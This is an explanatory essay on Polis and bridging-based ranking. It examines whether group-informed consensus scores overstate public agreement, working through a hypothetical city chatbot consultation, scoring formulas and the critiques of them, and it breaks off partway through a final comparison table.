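# Does Bridging-Based Ranking Overstate Public Agreement? Polis, Community Notes and Public Input to AI

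## How a Polis exercise turns votes into a report of agreement

Polis is an open-source web application for finding out what many people think about a question. Participants write short statements of opinion and vote on one another's statements, but they cannot reply to each other. Software then sorts the participants into groups that voted alike and picks out the statements that did well in every group. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), an analysis of 119 Polis exercises, lists local and national governments in Taiwan, Finland, Germany and elsewhere as Polis users. It also lists the AI company Anthropic, which used Polis with roughly a thousand US adults to draft a founding document for a language model.

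Picking out statements in this way is a form of bridging-based ranking, which places an item high when people who otherwise tend to disagree approve of it. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) contrasts it with the engagement-based ranking of most social media feeds, which favours whatever draws clicks, likes and comments. The two best-known uses of bridging-based ranking are Polis and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write explanatory notes on posts, and X shows a note widely only once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful.

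*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own account of the method, dates the first version to 2012. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Colin Megill and a couple of friends built it in Seattle after the Occupy Wall Street protests and the Arab Spring. It became famous in Taiwan. In 2014 the student-led Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings there over a trade agreement with China, and the government afterwards invited activists to create a platform for consulting the public. g0v, a community of civic programmers, built vTaiwan, with Polis as a key part, and in 2015 used it to consult the public on how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. The government did not have to follow the results, but in the Uber case it largely did.

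### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose a city council wants to put a chatbot on its website and have residents help write the chatbot's rules. The council is the convener, which means it sets up the Polis conversation, moderates it and reports the result. Small and colleagues advise against yes-or-no and leading questions because narrow prompts give people too few ways to differ, so the council asks, "How should the city's chatbot behave?"

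The council writes ten seed statements before voting opens so that the first visitors have something to vote on. The *Seed Comments* page of Polis' documentation recommends covering both sides of the issue, so the council includes both "The chatbot should decline medical questions" and "The chatbot should answer any lawful question an adult asks". Ten is fairly low, as the median convener in Gelauff's collection prepared 23. In the median conversation in that collection, seed statements made up about 18% of all statements by the end.

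Over two weeks, 200 residents follow the link. Each sees one statement at a time, of at most 140 characters, and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Vote routing, the rule that decides which statement comes next (the developers call it "comment routing"), draws at random but gives some statements better odds than others. Residents can also add statements they think are missing, and Polis automatically counts the author of each as agreeing with it. The *FAQ* from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, gives a ratio of roughly ten voters for every writer. At that ratio, perhaps twenty of the residents write statements. Together they submit 45, including "The chatbot should admit when it does not know the answer".

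The council reads these as they arrive. It has chosen strict moderation, so nobody else sees a new statement until the convener accepts it. Under the permissive setting, a statement goes out at once and the convener can remove it later. Of the 115 conversations for which Gelauff could establish the setting, 59 were strict. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* guide tells conveners to reject spam, duplicates and any statement that contains two ideas, since nobody can tell which of the two a voter had in mind. The council rejects seven statements. One of them is "The chatbot should work in every language spoken here, and it should never discuss elections", which the council splits into two new seeds. The resident who wrote the original is not told. By the end, the statement pool (everything available for voting) holds 50 statements, 12 from the council and 38 from residents.

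### Why nobody can reply, and why most of the table is empty

Polis participants cannot reply to a statement. A resident who finds "The chatbot should decline medical questions" too sweeping can vote on it and write a rival statement for others to vote on. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, told MIT Technology Review that removing replies takes away much of the motivation for trolling, and Small and colleagues add that threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026), a critical study from linguistic anthropology, reports two further reasons from Megill. He told a political scientist that most people on social media read without writing, and that voting takes them far less effort than commenting. He had earlier written on the Polis blog that doing away with replies "gets you a matrix".

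That last reason matters most for the method because an argument between two people has no obvious numerical form, whereas votes do. They go into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. The drawback is that participants can't ask what a statement means or attach a condition to their agreement.

A corner of the council's table might look like this:

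| | Make clear it is not a person | Decline medical questions | Answer any lawful question | Admit when it does not know | Remember earlier chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | +1 | +1 | | | |
| Resident 2 | | −1 | +1 | | |
| Resident 3 | +1 | | −1 | | 0 |
| Resident 4 | | | +1 | +1 | |

Resident 3 passed on the statement about remembering earlier chats, which means they saw it and declined to take a side. The other three residents have blanks there because they never voted on it. The full table has 200 rows and 50 columns, or 10,000 cells. If the average resident votes on 20 statements before closing the page, only 4,000 cells hold a vote. The observation rate is the share of possible votes that people cast, here 40%.

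Real tables are often emptier. Gelauff's median figures are 332 participants, 128 statements and 10,449 votes, enough votes to fill about a quarter of a table that size. Most of the gaps arise because people spend a little under four minutes on a first visit, whether the pool is large or small. The median participant got through 93% of the statements available to them where the convener kept the pool small, but 15% where new statements kept coming. Statements added later also leave gaps, because someone who votes on the first day can vote on a statement from the second week only by coming back, and about one participant in twelve does.

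The software has to handle the blanks before it can compare people. Residents 1 and 4 did not vote on any of the same statements, so their votes alone cannot show whether they think alike. Polis fills each blank with the average of the votes that statement received.

### What the report contains

Polis uses the completed table to compute opinion groups, clusters of participants who voted similarly. The calculation doesn't use age, party or neighbourhood. The software looks for between two and five groups and leaves out most people who cast fewer than seven votes. Suppose this removes 15 residents and the other 185 fall into Group A, with 110 people, and Group B, with 75. The software labels the groups only by letter, so whoever interprets the result has to read the votes and decide that A is roughly the cautious group and B the permissive one.

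Polis repeats this calculation as votes come in, and the convener can let participants watch the groups form. MIT Technology Review describes people responding by writing statements that might win votes from both sides. An ordinary opinion poll doesn't let respondents react to the results in this way. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that observers have reasonably asked whether Polis surveys a population or develops a consensus in it.

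The software also produces a report automatically, which breaks down the votes on each statement by group. For the council, with invented figures, part of it might read:

| Statement | Group A: agree | Group B: agree | Place in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot should make clear that it is not a person | 93% | 90% | Agreed on across groups |
| The chatbot should admit when it does not know the answer | 91% | 92% | Agreed on across groups |
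| The city should keep a record of every chat | 89% | 55% | Typical of Group A |
| The chatbot should decline medical questions | 84% | 21% | Divisive, and typical of Group A |
| The chatbot should answer any lawful question an adult asks | 24% | 86% | Divisive, and typical of Group B |
| The chatbot should remember earlier chats | 38% | 35% | Uncertain (36% passed) |

Polis sorts statements by their group-informed consensus score to find the ones agreed on across groups. The score multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so a single group with a low rate can keep a statement off the top of the list.

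A statement is typical of a group when the group's members voted a particular way on it much more often than everyone else did. Other groups may still mostly vote the same way. More than half of Group B also wants the city to keep records, but nearly all of Group A does, so the statement helps describe Group A. A statement is divisive when one group mostly accepts it and another mostly rejects it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Areas of uncertainty* describes a separate section for statements on which more than 30% of the people who saw them passed.

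The part of the report headed "How divisive was the conversation?" is easy to misread. It arranges the statements by how strongly a vote on each one predicts a person's position on Polis's two-dimensional map of opinion. Answering a question from phoqui in *Divisiveness/consensus metric in automatic report*, one of the developers admitted that people have sometimes confused this with the overall level of disagreement. A statement on which voters split evenly can still land near the "consensus" end if the split is unrelated to the main division in the conversation.

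Something like this may have happened to the campaign group Extinction Rebellion. Its summary of one exercise, *post assembly polis report*, begins its findings by saying that almost all the statements "were found to garner consensus", and points to the chart. It then mentions that on 14 of the 34 statements, fewer than 60% of participants chose "agree", which is well short of what most people would call consensus.

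### What conveners and the press repeat

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains that somebody usually writes a second report, which builds on the automatic one and tells a story about the opinion groups. The second report nearly always includes the number of groups, and Gelauff observes that facilitators, journalists and researchers all lead with that number. Later accounts also tend to include the list of statements that every group accepted. Connor quotes press coverage that praises Polis for finding consensus "where none seemed to exist".

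The Uber consultation shows what a Polis exercise can leave out between the votes and the report. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of participants who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained. These people formed two groups, one that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. MIT Technology Review's account ends with seven statements that "enjoyed almost universal approval", including "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime", and concludes that consensus had replaced the divide.

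Small and colleagues also celebrate the common ground, but their analysis still shows the divide. Both groups put safety first and wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer and whether Uber was already regulated enough.

The council's press release would probably also begin with residents' agreement that the chatbot should be honest about being a machine and about what it does not know. Medical questions, on which the council has a real choice to make, would appear further down or not at all.

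The Computational Democracy Project says in its FAQ that nothing prevents a thousand people from splitting evenly on every statement, but that "it never seems to" happen. Some statements always win over a large majority. People may agree more than their quarrels suggest. But it may also be that when participants can write whatever they like and software sorts the results by approval, a few popular statements will come out on top in almost any crowd. It is therefore unclear how much of the agreement a convener reports comes from the procedure rather than the people. The developers know of this problem, and the *Introduction* to the Project's methods guide lists "the danger of engineering false consensus" among the subjects to cover.

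## Four things "consensus" can mean, and the argument that it is manufactured

Whether a Polis report contains false consensus depends partly on what readers take "consensus" to mean. If the council announces that residents reached consensus on six rules for the chatbot, readers could understand that in at least four ways.

The simplest meaning is overall agreement, where a large share of everyone who voted on a statement agreed with it. Ordinary polls report this figure, but it can hide disagreement in a small group. Suppose Group A in the council's exercise had 160 members and Group B had 25, and that 152 people in A and two in B agreed with a statement. Overall agreement would be 83%, even though only 8% of Group B agreed.

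Cross-group agreement means that a large share of every group accepted the statement. Polis scores statements on this, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* page presents the score as a guard against the "tyranny of the majority". *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, uses a simpler measure called max-min agreement. It ranks each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, so the statement above would count as 8% rather than 83%. Overall agreement and the lowest group's agreement can also be close. The top statement on *Polis Deliberation Mirror*, a web page built from the votes of 62 people in a March 2026 exercise on AI, is that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them. It had 94% support overall and 88% in the least supportive of three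 groups.

Package acceptance means that people accept a whole set of statements together. The council needs this if it plans to adopt all six rules, because residents will live with all six at once. Uruguay held a national referendum that put 150 policy positions to voters as a single yes or no. According to Liz Barry, in *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, 16,000 people used Polis to go through the same positions topic by topic. Polis could show which positions people liked, while the referendum could show whether voters would accept all of them together.

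Finally, consensus can mean negotiated agreement, a position people reach by hearing one another's reasons, changing the wording and adding conditions. Residents who began on opposite sides of the medical question might agree that a chatbot should explain general health information and refer personal questions to a doctor, a compromise neither side had proposed. Polis participants can write a compromise like that and see how others vote on it, but they cannot work on it together.

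### Five popular statements that nobody accepts together

It is easy to slide from cross-group agreement to package acceptance, because a list of popular statements looks like a programme. A small example shows how far apart they can be. Take two groups of 100 people and five statements. Everyone votes on everything, and each person rejects exactly one statement, with the rejections spread evenly. Both groups then look like this:

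| Members of each group | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 20 people | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 20 people | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 20 people | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 20 people | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
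| Agreement in each group | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Each of the five statements has 80% agreement in both groups, and a convener could fairly call each one common ground. But only 60% of people accept any given pair, 40% accept any given three, and nobody accepts all five.

If the same 20 people in each group had instead rejected all five statements, 80% would accept the whole set, and the bottom row of the table would be the same. So given only the agreement rates, the share of people who accept all five could be anywhere from zero to 80%. The convener could check the individual votes, but in a real exercise few people may have voted on all five statements.

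Even a full table of votes on individual rules wouldn't quite settle whether people accept the rules as a package. Someone who dislikes one of five rules may still accept all five as a fair bargain, while someone who likes each rule may find them too burdensome together. The convener has to ask people about the package itself.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) shows how this shift in meaning happens in practice. It uses max-min agreement as "a proxy for consensus" and has GPT-4 turn the best-scoring responses into policy clauses. Each clause gets a justification score, calculated by multiplying the agreement behind a response by how strongly that response implies the clause. For example, agreement of 0.6 and an implication score of 0.8 give 0.48. The paper then calls the draft policy "a strong reflection of informed public consensus". But all the agreement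 scores are for single responses, so they can't establish how many people would accept the draft as a whole.

### The Dutch association that gave up on Polis

Connor's critique concerns the difference between a list of popular statements and a position reached by talking. It began with a complaint from Rogier de la Rive Box, whom Connor contacted while looking into participatory democracy in the Netherlands. De la Rive Box leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam. The association had tried Polis once and dropped it. He wrote in an email that the software had identified consensus even though there were "no substantive connections between the statements". He believes that consensus takes "physical discussion", and his association is now building its own alternative. The association was also concerned about data protection, since Polis is American.

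He described the software correctly. Small and colleagues present it as a strength of Polis that it assumes no relationship between statements except that people can compare them. The calculation uses only the votes and would work just as well if participants voted on pictures. A consensus list may therefore put a statement about parking next to one about the library, and the method has no way to combine them into a position.

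That is a good reason not to call the list a package or a negotiated agreement, but it isn't evidence that participants disagreed with anything on it. The case also rests on little evidence, because Connor gives neither the topic of the experiment nor the votes, and reports finding no other public critique like it.

Connor's larger argument rests on different material: press coverage of Polis, data from past conversations, and the developers' papers, lectures and interviews, mainly those of Christopher Small and Colin Megill. Nobody at the Computational Democracy Project responded when Connor tried to contact them. Connor concludes that the developers have changed consensus from "a discursive achievement", something people brought about by talking, into "a computationally surfaced pattern".

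The best evidence for this is a 2018 talk to programmers in which Small compared a diagram of Athenian democracy to a software design and described the difficulty of reaching agreement as a "signal problem". Small said Taiwan had found that once you take out the political manoeuvring and horse trading, there are pieces of shared thinking that can bring the sides together. Connor objects that the conflict is part of politics and can't be filtered out as noise. Connor also doubts that votes on isolated sentences can stand for public opinion at all, because people form their opinions in relation to others, and calls the result "illusions of consensus".

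This is a persuasive account of how the developers talk, but a weaker account of Polis exercises, because lectures and press articles can't show what participants meant by their votes or whether they would still have agreed after a discussion.

Discussion also relies on procedures that can shape its outcome. Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, studies mini-publics, small assemblies of citizens who deliberate on behalf of a wider public, and treats their consensus as partly a product of the meeting's practical arrangements. A facilitator with a flip chart and a deadline can push people towards agreement. Discussion may still be worth having for other reasons. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* argues that assemblies give people practice in the skills democracy depends on, whatever they end up recommending.

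### "A step in a process"

Polis's developers generally reply that it was never meant to settle a question. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Facilitation* page, a Polis conversation "does not itself deliver a readymade decision", and its results feed into later steps. Barry recommends using Polis early in a process to collect issues, and in the middle to understand the range of opinion. It is unsuitable at the end because it cannot "affix a stamp of approval", and for that Barry recommends a referendum where one is available. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, can start its own discussions from the points of convergence. Austria's national climate assembly instead drafted preliminary policy statements first, then put them to thousands of Austrians through Polis before settling its recommendations.

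Others who work with Polis describe it similarly. *Listening at Scale with Polis* (2021), by Hypha, a technology co-operative that has contributed to the software, calls it a "decision-supporting tool" for mapping opinion. The facilitator's account in *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* describes Polis's consensus as pragmatic, meaning enough agreement to take a step forward and make longer deliberation possible.

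This answers a good deal of the criticism. An assembly looking for a starting point doesn't need five statements that already fit together, since its members can work out how they do. De la Rive Box's own solution, as Connor reports it, was to discuss the Polis statements in person, which is roughly what the Project recommends.

The Computational Democracy Project does not always keep to this modest role. In the same guide, Barry proposes running a conversation on each section of a document, even a constitution, and trusting Polis to surface "consensed-upon points for inclusion in the final document". In the introduction to its methods guide, the Project describes Polis as a tool that "both depicts and produces the public will".

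Depicting consensus and producing it call for different standards, and the Computational Democracy Project accepts that Polis can be criticized in either role. If Polis is a survey, showing people the results halfway through may bias their answers. If it is a way of building consensus, that influence is part of the purpose, but the agreement is then among the participants, and a convener can't simply attribute it to the whole city.

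Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to represent it. Polling relies on the assumption that a random sample can stand for the population. Polis relies on what they call the bridging hypothesis, that a statement represents a group if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. They suggest using the results as a compass, which helps a public find its direction without prescribing the route.

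If they are right, every measure of public opinion is manufactured in the weak sense that a procedure produced it, so this complaint isn't specific to Polis. The serious charge is that Polis's procedure adds agreement that the participants' views don't support.

### The argument in five premises

That charge accepts cross-group agreement as a fair meaning of consensus and disputes the results. Set out in full, it runs:

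1. Polis picks the statements on its consensus list because they won agreement.
2. The opinion groups are artefacts of the software's calculation.
3. The statement pool is skewed towards statements that almost anyone would accept.
4. Vote routing favours those agreeable statements.
5. The statements that reach the top are too vague or too trivial to guide action.

Therefore, what a convener reports is largely apparent consensus, more agreement than the participants' views on the whole question would support.

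Each of the first four premises gives a separate reason to expect inflated agreement, and the fifth would be a problem even if the agreement were real, so refuting one premise doesn't defeat the argument. Some premises also need more proof than others.

The first premise is true by design, so the dispute is over how much the selection distorts the results. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who agree within their parties and never across them, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a view on a couple of issues. Ranking issues by agreement in the least supportive group would put those issues first, with the support of one person in a hundred on each side. But if nearly every statement in the pool did well in every group, showing only the top six would mislead hardly anyone. The best evidence against this premise would be a complete set of results in which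 the hard choices also drew wide agreement. It would also count against the premise if new participants voted on the top statements and liked them as much as the original ones did.

The Computational Democracy Project itself notes that the score "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen. Gelauff points out that the software's search for groups starts at two, so it will look for a division even in a crowd that has no meaningful one. The premise would be much weaker where the groups match a division that people outside the exercise would recognise, as they did in the Uber case. It would also be weaker if a statement kept its high agreement when the convener regrouped the participants by another method, or by party or neighbourhood.

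The claim about the pool is the hardest to test, because a public that really agrees would also write many statements that are easy to agree with. To test the claim, the convener needs statements from another source, such as the options before a legislature or the demands of organised opponents. If participants accepted those as readily as their own, that would be evidence against the claim.

The routing formula that Small and colleagues published makes a statement more likely to appear as its agreement rate rises, although the Computational Democracy Project says in its FAQ that divisive statements get priority. Polis gave all statements equal odds until January 2018, and a bug made it do so again from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff suggests using the bug period as a natural experiment. If conversations from that period contain as much agreement as the others, routing is probably not the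 cause of the agreement. The Uber consultation is already slight evidence that it isn't. The consultation took place in 2015, before Polis had weighted routing, and the two sides still agreed on safety and fair regulation.

The complaint about vagueness has some support in the same consultation. Small and colleagues report that the anti-Uber group tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. Connor raises the worry mainly about consensus statements that the language model Claude wrote for an exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, but it applies to human authors too. If statements that specify who should do what, and at what cost, still won support from every group, that would count against the premise.

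A finding that ambiguous statements do no better than clear ones would do the same, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports this. In four Polis datasets, ambiguity was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with cross-group agreement. But clear statements can still be trivial. "The chatbot should admit when it does not know the answer" is clear, but the council would probably have adopted it without asking anyone.

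## How the group-informed consensus score works

Polis does its selecting with one short formula. For each opinion group, take the number of members who agreed with a statement and add 1, then divide by the number who voted on it plus 2. Multiply the fractions for all the groups together. With two groups, A and B:

score = (agrees in A + 1) / (votes in A + 2) × (agrees in B + 1) / (votes in B + 2)

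The Computational Democracy Project describes each fraction as an estimate of the probability that a random member of the group will agree. The score is therefore roughly the chance that people drawn at random, one from each group, would all agree with the statement.

The added 1 and 2 matter mostly when votes are scarce. They make one agree out of one vote count as 2/3 rather than 100%, and they make a group with no votes count as 1/2, which avoids dividing by zero. With 90 agrees out of 100 votes, they only lower the result from 0.90 to 0.89. They also give a statement nobody has voted on a score of 0.25 in a conversation with two groups, which is higher than many statements that people have read and split over.

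Small and colleagues divide by the total number of votes on the statement, including passes. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of bridging scores, does the same in a version of the formula that it checks against Polis's official scores. A pass therefore lowers the score exactly as much as a disagree does, while leaving the statement blank has no effect.

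Counting passes can change the score a lot. In the council's report, 38% of Group A and 35% of Group B agreed that the chatbot should remember earlier chats, and 36% of voters passed. With passes counted, the score is about 0.13, ignoring the added constants. If the passes were spread evenly between the groups and the software left them out, agreement would rise to 59% and 55%, and the score to 0.32. Counting passes is more cautious because leaving out people who took no side inflates agreement. But it gives the same score whether the rest of a group opposes a statement or is undecided.

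### Four statements compared

Suppose two groups have each cast 100 votes on four statements:

| Statement | Agrees in A | Agrees in B | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loved by one group, weak in the other | 90 | 30 | 60% | 91/102 × 31/102 = 0.27 |
| Fairly popular in both | 60 | 60 | 60% | 61/102 × 61/102 = 0.36 |
| Divisive | 95 | 5 | 50% | 96/102 × 6/102 = 0.055 |
| Rejected by both | 5 | 5 | 5% | 6/102 × 6/102 = 0.003 |

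An ordinary poll would report the top two statements as equally popular. The product gives them different scores because the strong support in Group A doesn't fully make up for the weak support in Group B. The divisive statement scores far lower, although half of all voters like it.

The score in the last row is harder to defend as a measure of consensus. If everyone who didn't agree voted disagree, 95 people in each group think that statement is wrong. The two groups hold opposite opinions on the divisive statement, yet it scores 16 times as high. The formula measures only shared acceptance, but two groups can also agree by rejecting the same statement.

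### What happens to things everyone rejects

Suppose a resident in the council's exercise submits "The chatbot may pass residents' questions on to advertisers", and 95 of 100 people in each group disagree. The statement scores 0.003 and ranks last. If the resident had instead written "The chatbot must never pass residents' questions on to advertisers", and everyone who disagreed with the first version had agreed with this one, it would have scored 0.89 and probably ranked first. Blair and colleagues assume that a rational voter would reverse their vote when a statement is logically negated. Real voters may be less consistent, but the wording would still greatly affect the score.

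When all groups reject a statement that would permit something, their agreement therefore doesn't show up in the ranking. In this case the score understates public agreement, the opposite of what Polis is accused of. This is also a practical problem for anyone writing rules for a chatbot, because the things nobody wants it to do may be the most useful part of the result.

Besides describing each group, Polis's interface can show what Small and colleagues call a list of majority opinions, which can include statements that most people rejected. The evidence for this is a bug report, *Unexpected behavior in beeswarm (consensus vs divisive) visualization*, about a statement that most people in the conversation seemed to disagree with. The user who reported it was surprised to find the statement at the far "divisive" end of the report's chart, and noticed that it also appeared in the "Majority"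 view. The chart doesn't measure the level of disagreement. The user had also understood "Majority" to mean what most people agreed with, and other readers could easily make the same mistake.

The group descriptions are less helpful for finding shared rejections. To represent a group, Polis first looks for statements its members were unusually likely to accept, and uses ones they were unusually likely to reject only if it finds none. So a convener who copies out the ten highest-scoring statements will miss shared rejections, and one who reads only the group descriptions may miss them too.

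Adding a second score would be easy. The *Changelog* for polis-community's independent reimplementation of Polis's calculations lists a "disagree variant" of group-informed consensus. Counting disagrees instead of agrees in the original formula would give the statement about advertisers a score of 0.89 without anyone having to reword it.

### Why 0.64 in one conversation can equal 0.41 in another

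The score tends to fall as the number of groups rises, because each group adds another fraction to the multiplication and almost all of these fractions are well below 1. If 80% of people in every group agree with a statement, the score is about 0.64 with two groups (0.8 × 0.8), 0.51 with three and 0.41 with four. The level of agreement is the same in each case, but four people chosen at random, one from each group, are less likely to all agree than two are.

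The top statement on the *Polis Deliberation Mirror* page, about teaching children to question AI, had at least 88% support in each of three groups. Going by that figure alone, its score could be as low as 0.68. A statement with 83% support in each of two groups would score slightly higher, at 0.69. So a convener can't apply one pass mark, such as 0.6, to every conversation, or use scores to show that one city is more united than another.

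The number of groups can also change during a single conversation. To limit this, Small and colleagues had Polis adopt a new number only after it comes out best at least four times in a row. But if Group B then splits in two, the score of a statement with 80% support in every group drops from 0.64 to 0.51, even if no one changes a vote.

A simple fix is to take the square root of the product when there are two groups, the cube root when there are three, and so on. A statement with 80% support in every group then scores 0.8 however many groups there are. *feat* (nicobao, 2025), a set of code changes that polis-community adopted in March 2026, does this in Agora, an alternative to Polis's calculations. Agora also multiplies each group's agreement rate by one minus its disagreement rate. A group with 50 agrees and 50 disagrees then contributes 0.25, while one with 50 agrees and 50 passes contributes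 nearly 0.5. The accompanying explanation gives the example of a group where 80% agree and 60% disagree, which can't happen when each person has one vote, but the criticism of the original formula is fair.

Taking a root doesn't change the order of statements within a conversation, so it can't undo the effect of splitting a group on their ranking. Suppose one statement has 90% support in group A and 60% in group B, and another has 60% in A and 85% in B. Multiplying the rates gives the first statement 0.54 and the second 0.51. If B splits into two groups that still vote alike, B's rate counts twice, and the scores become 0.32 and 0.43, which puts the second statement ahead.

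### What the product guards against

The obvious alternative is to rank statements by overall agreement, as a plain majority would. Take the earlier statement that won over a group of 160 but almost nobody in a group of 25, and add a second with moderate support in both:

| | Agrees in larger group (160) | Agrees in smaller group (25) | Overall agreement | Lowest group | Product score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
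| First statement | 152 | 2 | 83% | 8% | 0.10 |
| Second statement | 112 | 18 | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Ranking by overall agreement puts the first statement on top. Under that ranking, if the larger group voted the same way on everything, it could fill the list with statements the smaller group strongly dislikes. Ranking by the product reverses the order. The Computational Democracy Project wants this result, so that a statement with 70 to 80% support in every group beats one that ranks high because a couple of large groups support it. Makers of other tools built on the same idea also advertise this property. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus* says the result "is not a majority vote" and that groups get equal weight whatever their size.

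This is a strong case for multiplying across groups, and it counts against a simple version of the claim that Polis inflates agreement. A statement that one group dislikes has a harder time reaching the top under this formula than in an ordinary poll of the same people.

But the protection depends on how many votes a group has cast. If all 25 members of the smaller group reject a statement, their fraction is 1/27, and the score can't exceed 0.04 however popular the statement is in other groups. If only three members have voted on it and all three reject it, their fraction is 1/5 and the ceiling rises to 0.2. The constants that keep a single vote from counting for too much also weaken the veto of a group that is very small or whose members have mostly not seen the statement.

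People who don't form a group of their own can't veto a statement. If 20 people in each of two groups of 100 object strongly to a statement and everyone else accepts it, the score is about 0.63, much the same as if the objectors had passed.

A statement can rank first without having especially high support. Blair and colleagues recalculated the scores in a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, in which 339 people voted on 54 statements. The statement with the highest product, a prediction that customers would have to pay more and might cut back, had 59% approval. Another, which called the new wage an imperfect but good start on income inequality, had 72%.

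### The product and the minimum

Remesh, a commercial platform for large online dialogues, uses the stricter max-min rule, which scores a statement by the level of agreement in its least supportive group. The organiser typically chooses the groups in advance. The score is easy to read because 70% means that at least 70% of every group agrees, whether there are two groups or ten.

The two rules can differ on which statement is more bridging. Suppose everyone in Group A agrees with one statement but only 45 of 100 people in Group B do, while 65% of each group agrees with a second statement. The product is 0.45 for the first and 0.42 for the second, so Polis would rank the first higher. The minimum puts the second ahead, by 65% to 45%. A reader who sees the first statement on a list of things "agreed on across groups" would probably not guess that fewer than half of Group B agreed with it.

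The minimum has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the least supportive group. A statement with 31% support in both groups ranks above one with 90% in group A and 30% in group B, even though the second has nearly twice as many supporters overall. The product correctly ranks the second statement higher, at 0.27 against about 0.10.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* uses the minimum of the groups' agreement rates, but acknowledges that this ignores group size and is "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment". The paper offers a more flexible formula, a weighted average of the groups' agreement rates. Each group's weight is e^(α(b − a)) × s^β, where a is the group's agreement rate, b is the lowest rate in any group and s is the group's share of the population. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives overall agreement. As α grows, groups with higher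 agreement rates lose weight and the result moves towards the minimum.

For two equal groups with 90% and 30% agreement, the result is 60% when α is 0, about 44% when α is 2, and close to 30% when α is very large. The paper treats the choice of α as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation. A convener who picks a scoring rule decides how much a reluctant group's objection should count.

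### Groups of 70 and 30

For two groups of equal size and a fixed number of supporters, the product and the minimum are both highest when support is split evenly between the groups. Blair and colleagues show that when the groups differ in size, the product and the minimum are highest at different splits.

Take 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement with 60 approvers. If 60% of each group approves, that is 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller. If the approvers instead come in equal numbers from both groups, 30 people in the larger group approve and so does everyone in the smaller. Leaving out the added constants, the rules compare as follows:

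| | Larger group (70) | Smaller group (30) | Overall agreement | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 42 approve (60%) | 18 approve (60%) | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Equal numbers | 30 approve (43%) | 30 approve (100%) | 60% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

For a fixed total number of approvals, the lower of the two groups' approval rates is highest when the rates are equal, but the product of the rates is highest when both groups have the same number of approvers. One more approver raises the smaller group's rate by 3.3 percentage points but the larger group's by only 1.4. Starting from equal rates, each approval moved from the larger group to the smaller therefore raises the product until the numbers of approvers are equal.

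We can also count the pairs of approvers from different groups, which Blair and colleagues call connections. There are 42 × 18 = 756 connections when the groups approve at equal rates, and 30 × 30 = 900 when equal numbers approve from each group. For groups of fixed size, ranking by the product is the same as ranking by connections. A connection is a reasonable notion of a bridge, since it joins two people on different sides who both approve.

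But the formula is awkward for reporting public agreement. It is meant to stop a majority from overruling a minority, yet it can favour a statement that most of the majority doesn't approve of over one with 60% support in both groups. In the version with the higher product, 40 of the 70 people in the larger group don't approve of the statement, and they make up 40% of all participants.

The product also depends on how the people who disapprove are divided between the groups. If the groups had 50 members each instead of 70 and 30, with 30 approvers still in each, the product would fall from 0.43 to 0.36. The 40 disapprovers, who all belonged to the larger group before, would now be split equally between the two.

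Blair and colleagues see a case for either order. Opposition from both sides could be more worrying than opposition from one, for the same reason that support from both sides is more impressive. But researchers who study veto rights argue that a voting rule should avoid leaving a large, like-minded group dissatisfied. Blair and colleagues leave the dispute open and propose a score that depends only on how many people approve in each group. The score is four times the share of all participants who approve and belong to A, times the share who approve and belong to B, which comes to 0.36 in both cases. They then average the score over many ways of dividing the participants.

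## What a list of top-ranked statements can and cannot show

Any of these formulas will rank some statement first, even in a city whose residents agree about almost nothing. So the existence of a "most agreed" list is not evidence of agreement. The agreement rates on the list are evidence of how much people agree, but only about the statements listed.

### Two cities with the same top ten

Suppose the council's exercise and another in a neighbouring city each end with 100 statements and two opinion groups of equal size, and everyone votes agree or disagree on every statement. The same ten statements come top in both cities, with 92% agreement in each group. In the first city, another 80 statements have 80% agreement in both groups, and on the last ten, 90% of one group agrees but only 10% of the other does. In the second city, all 90 of the other statements divide the groups this way, with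 Group A in favour of half and Group B in favour of the rest.

Both councils could issue the same press release about their top ten, and nobody could work out from it which city was which. Other figures from the same votes separate them immediately:

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in each group, top ten statements | 92% | 92% |
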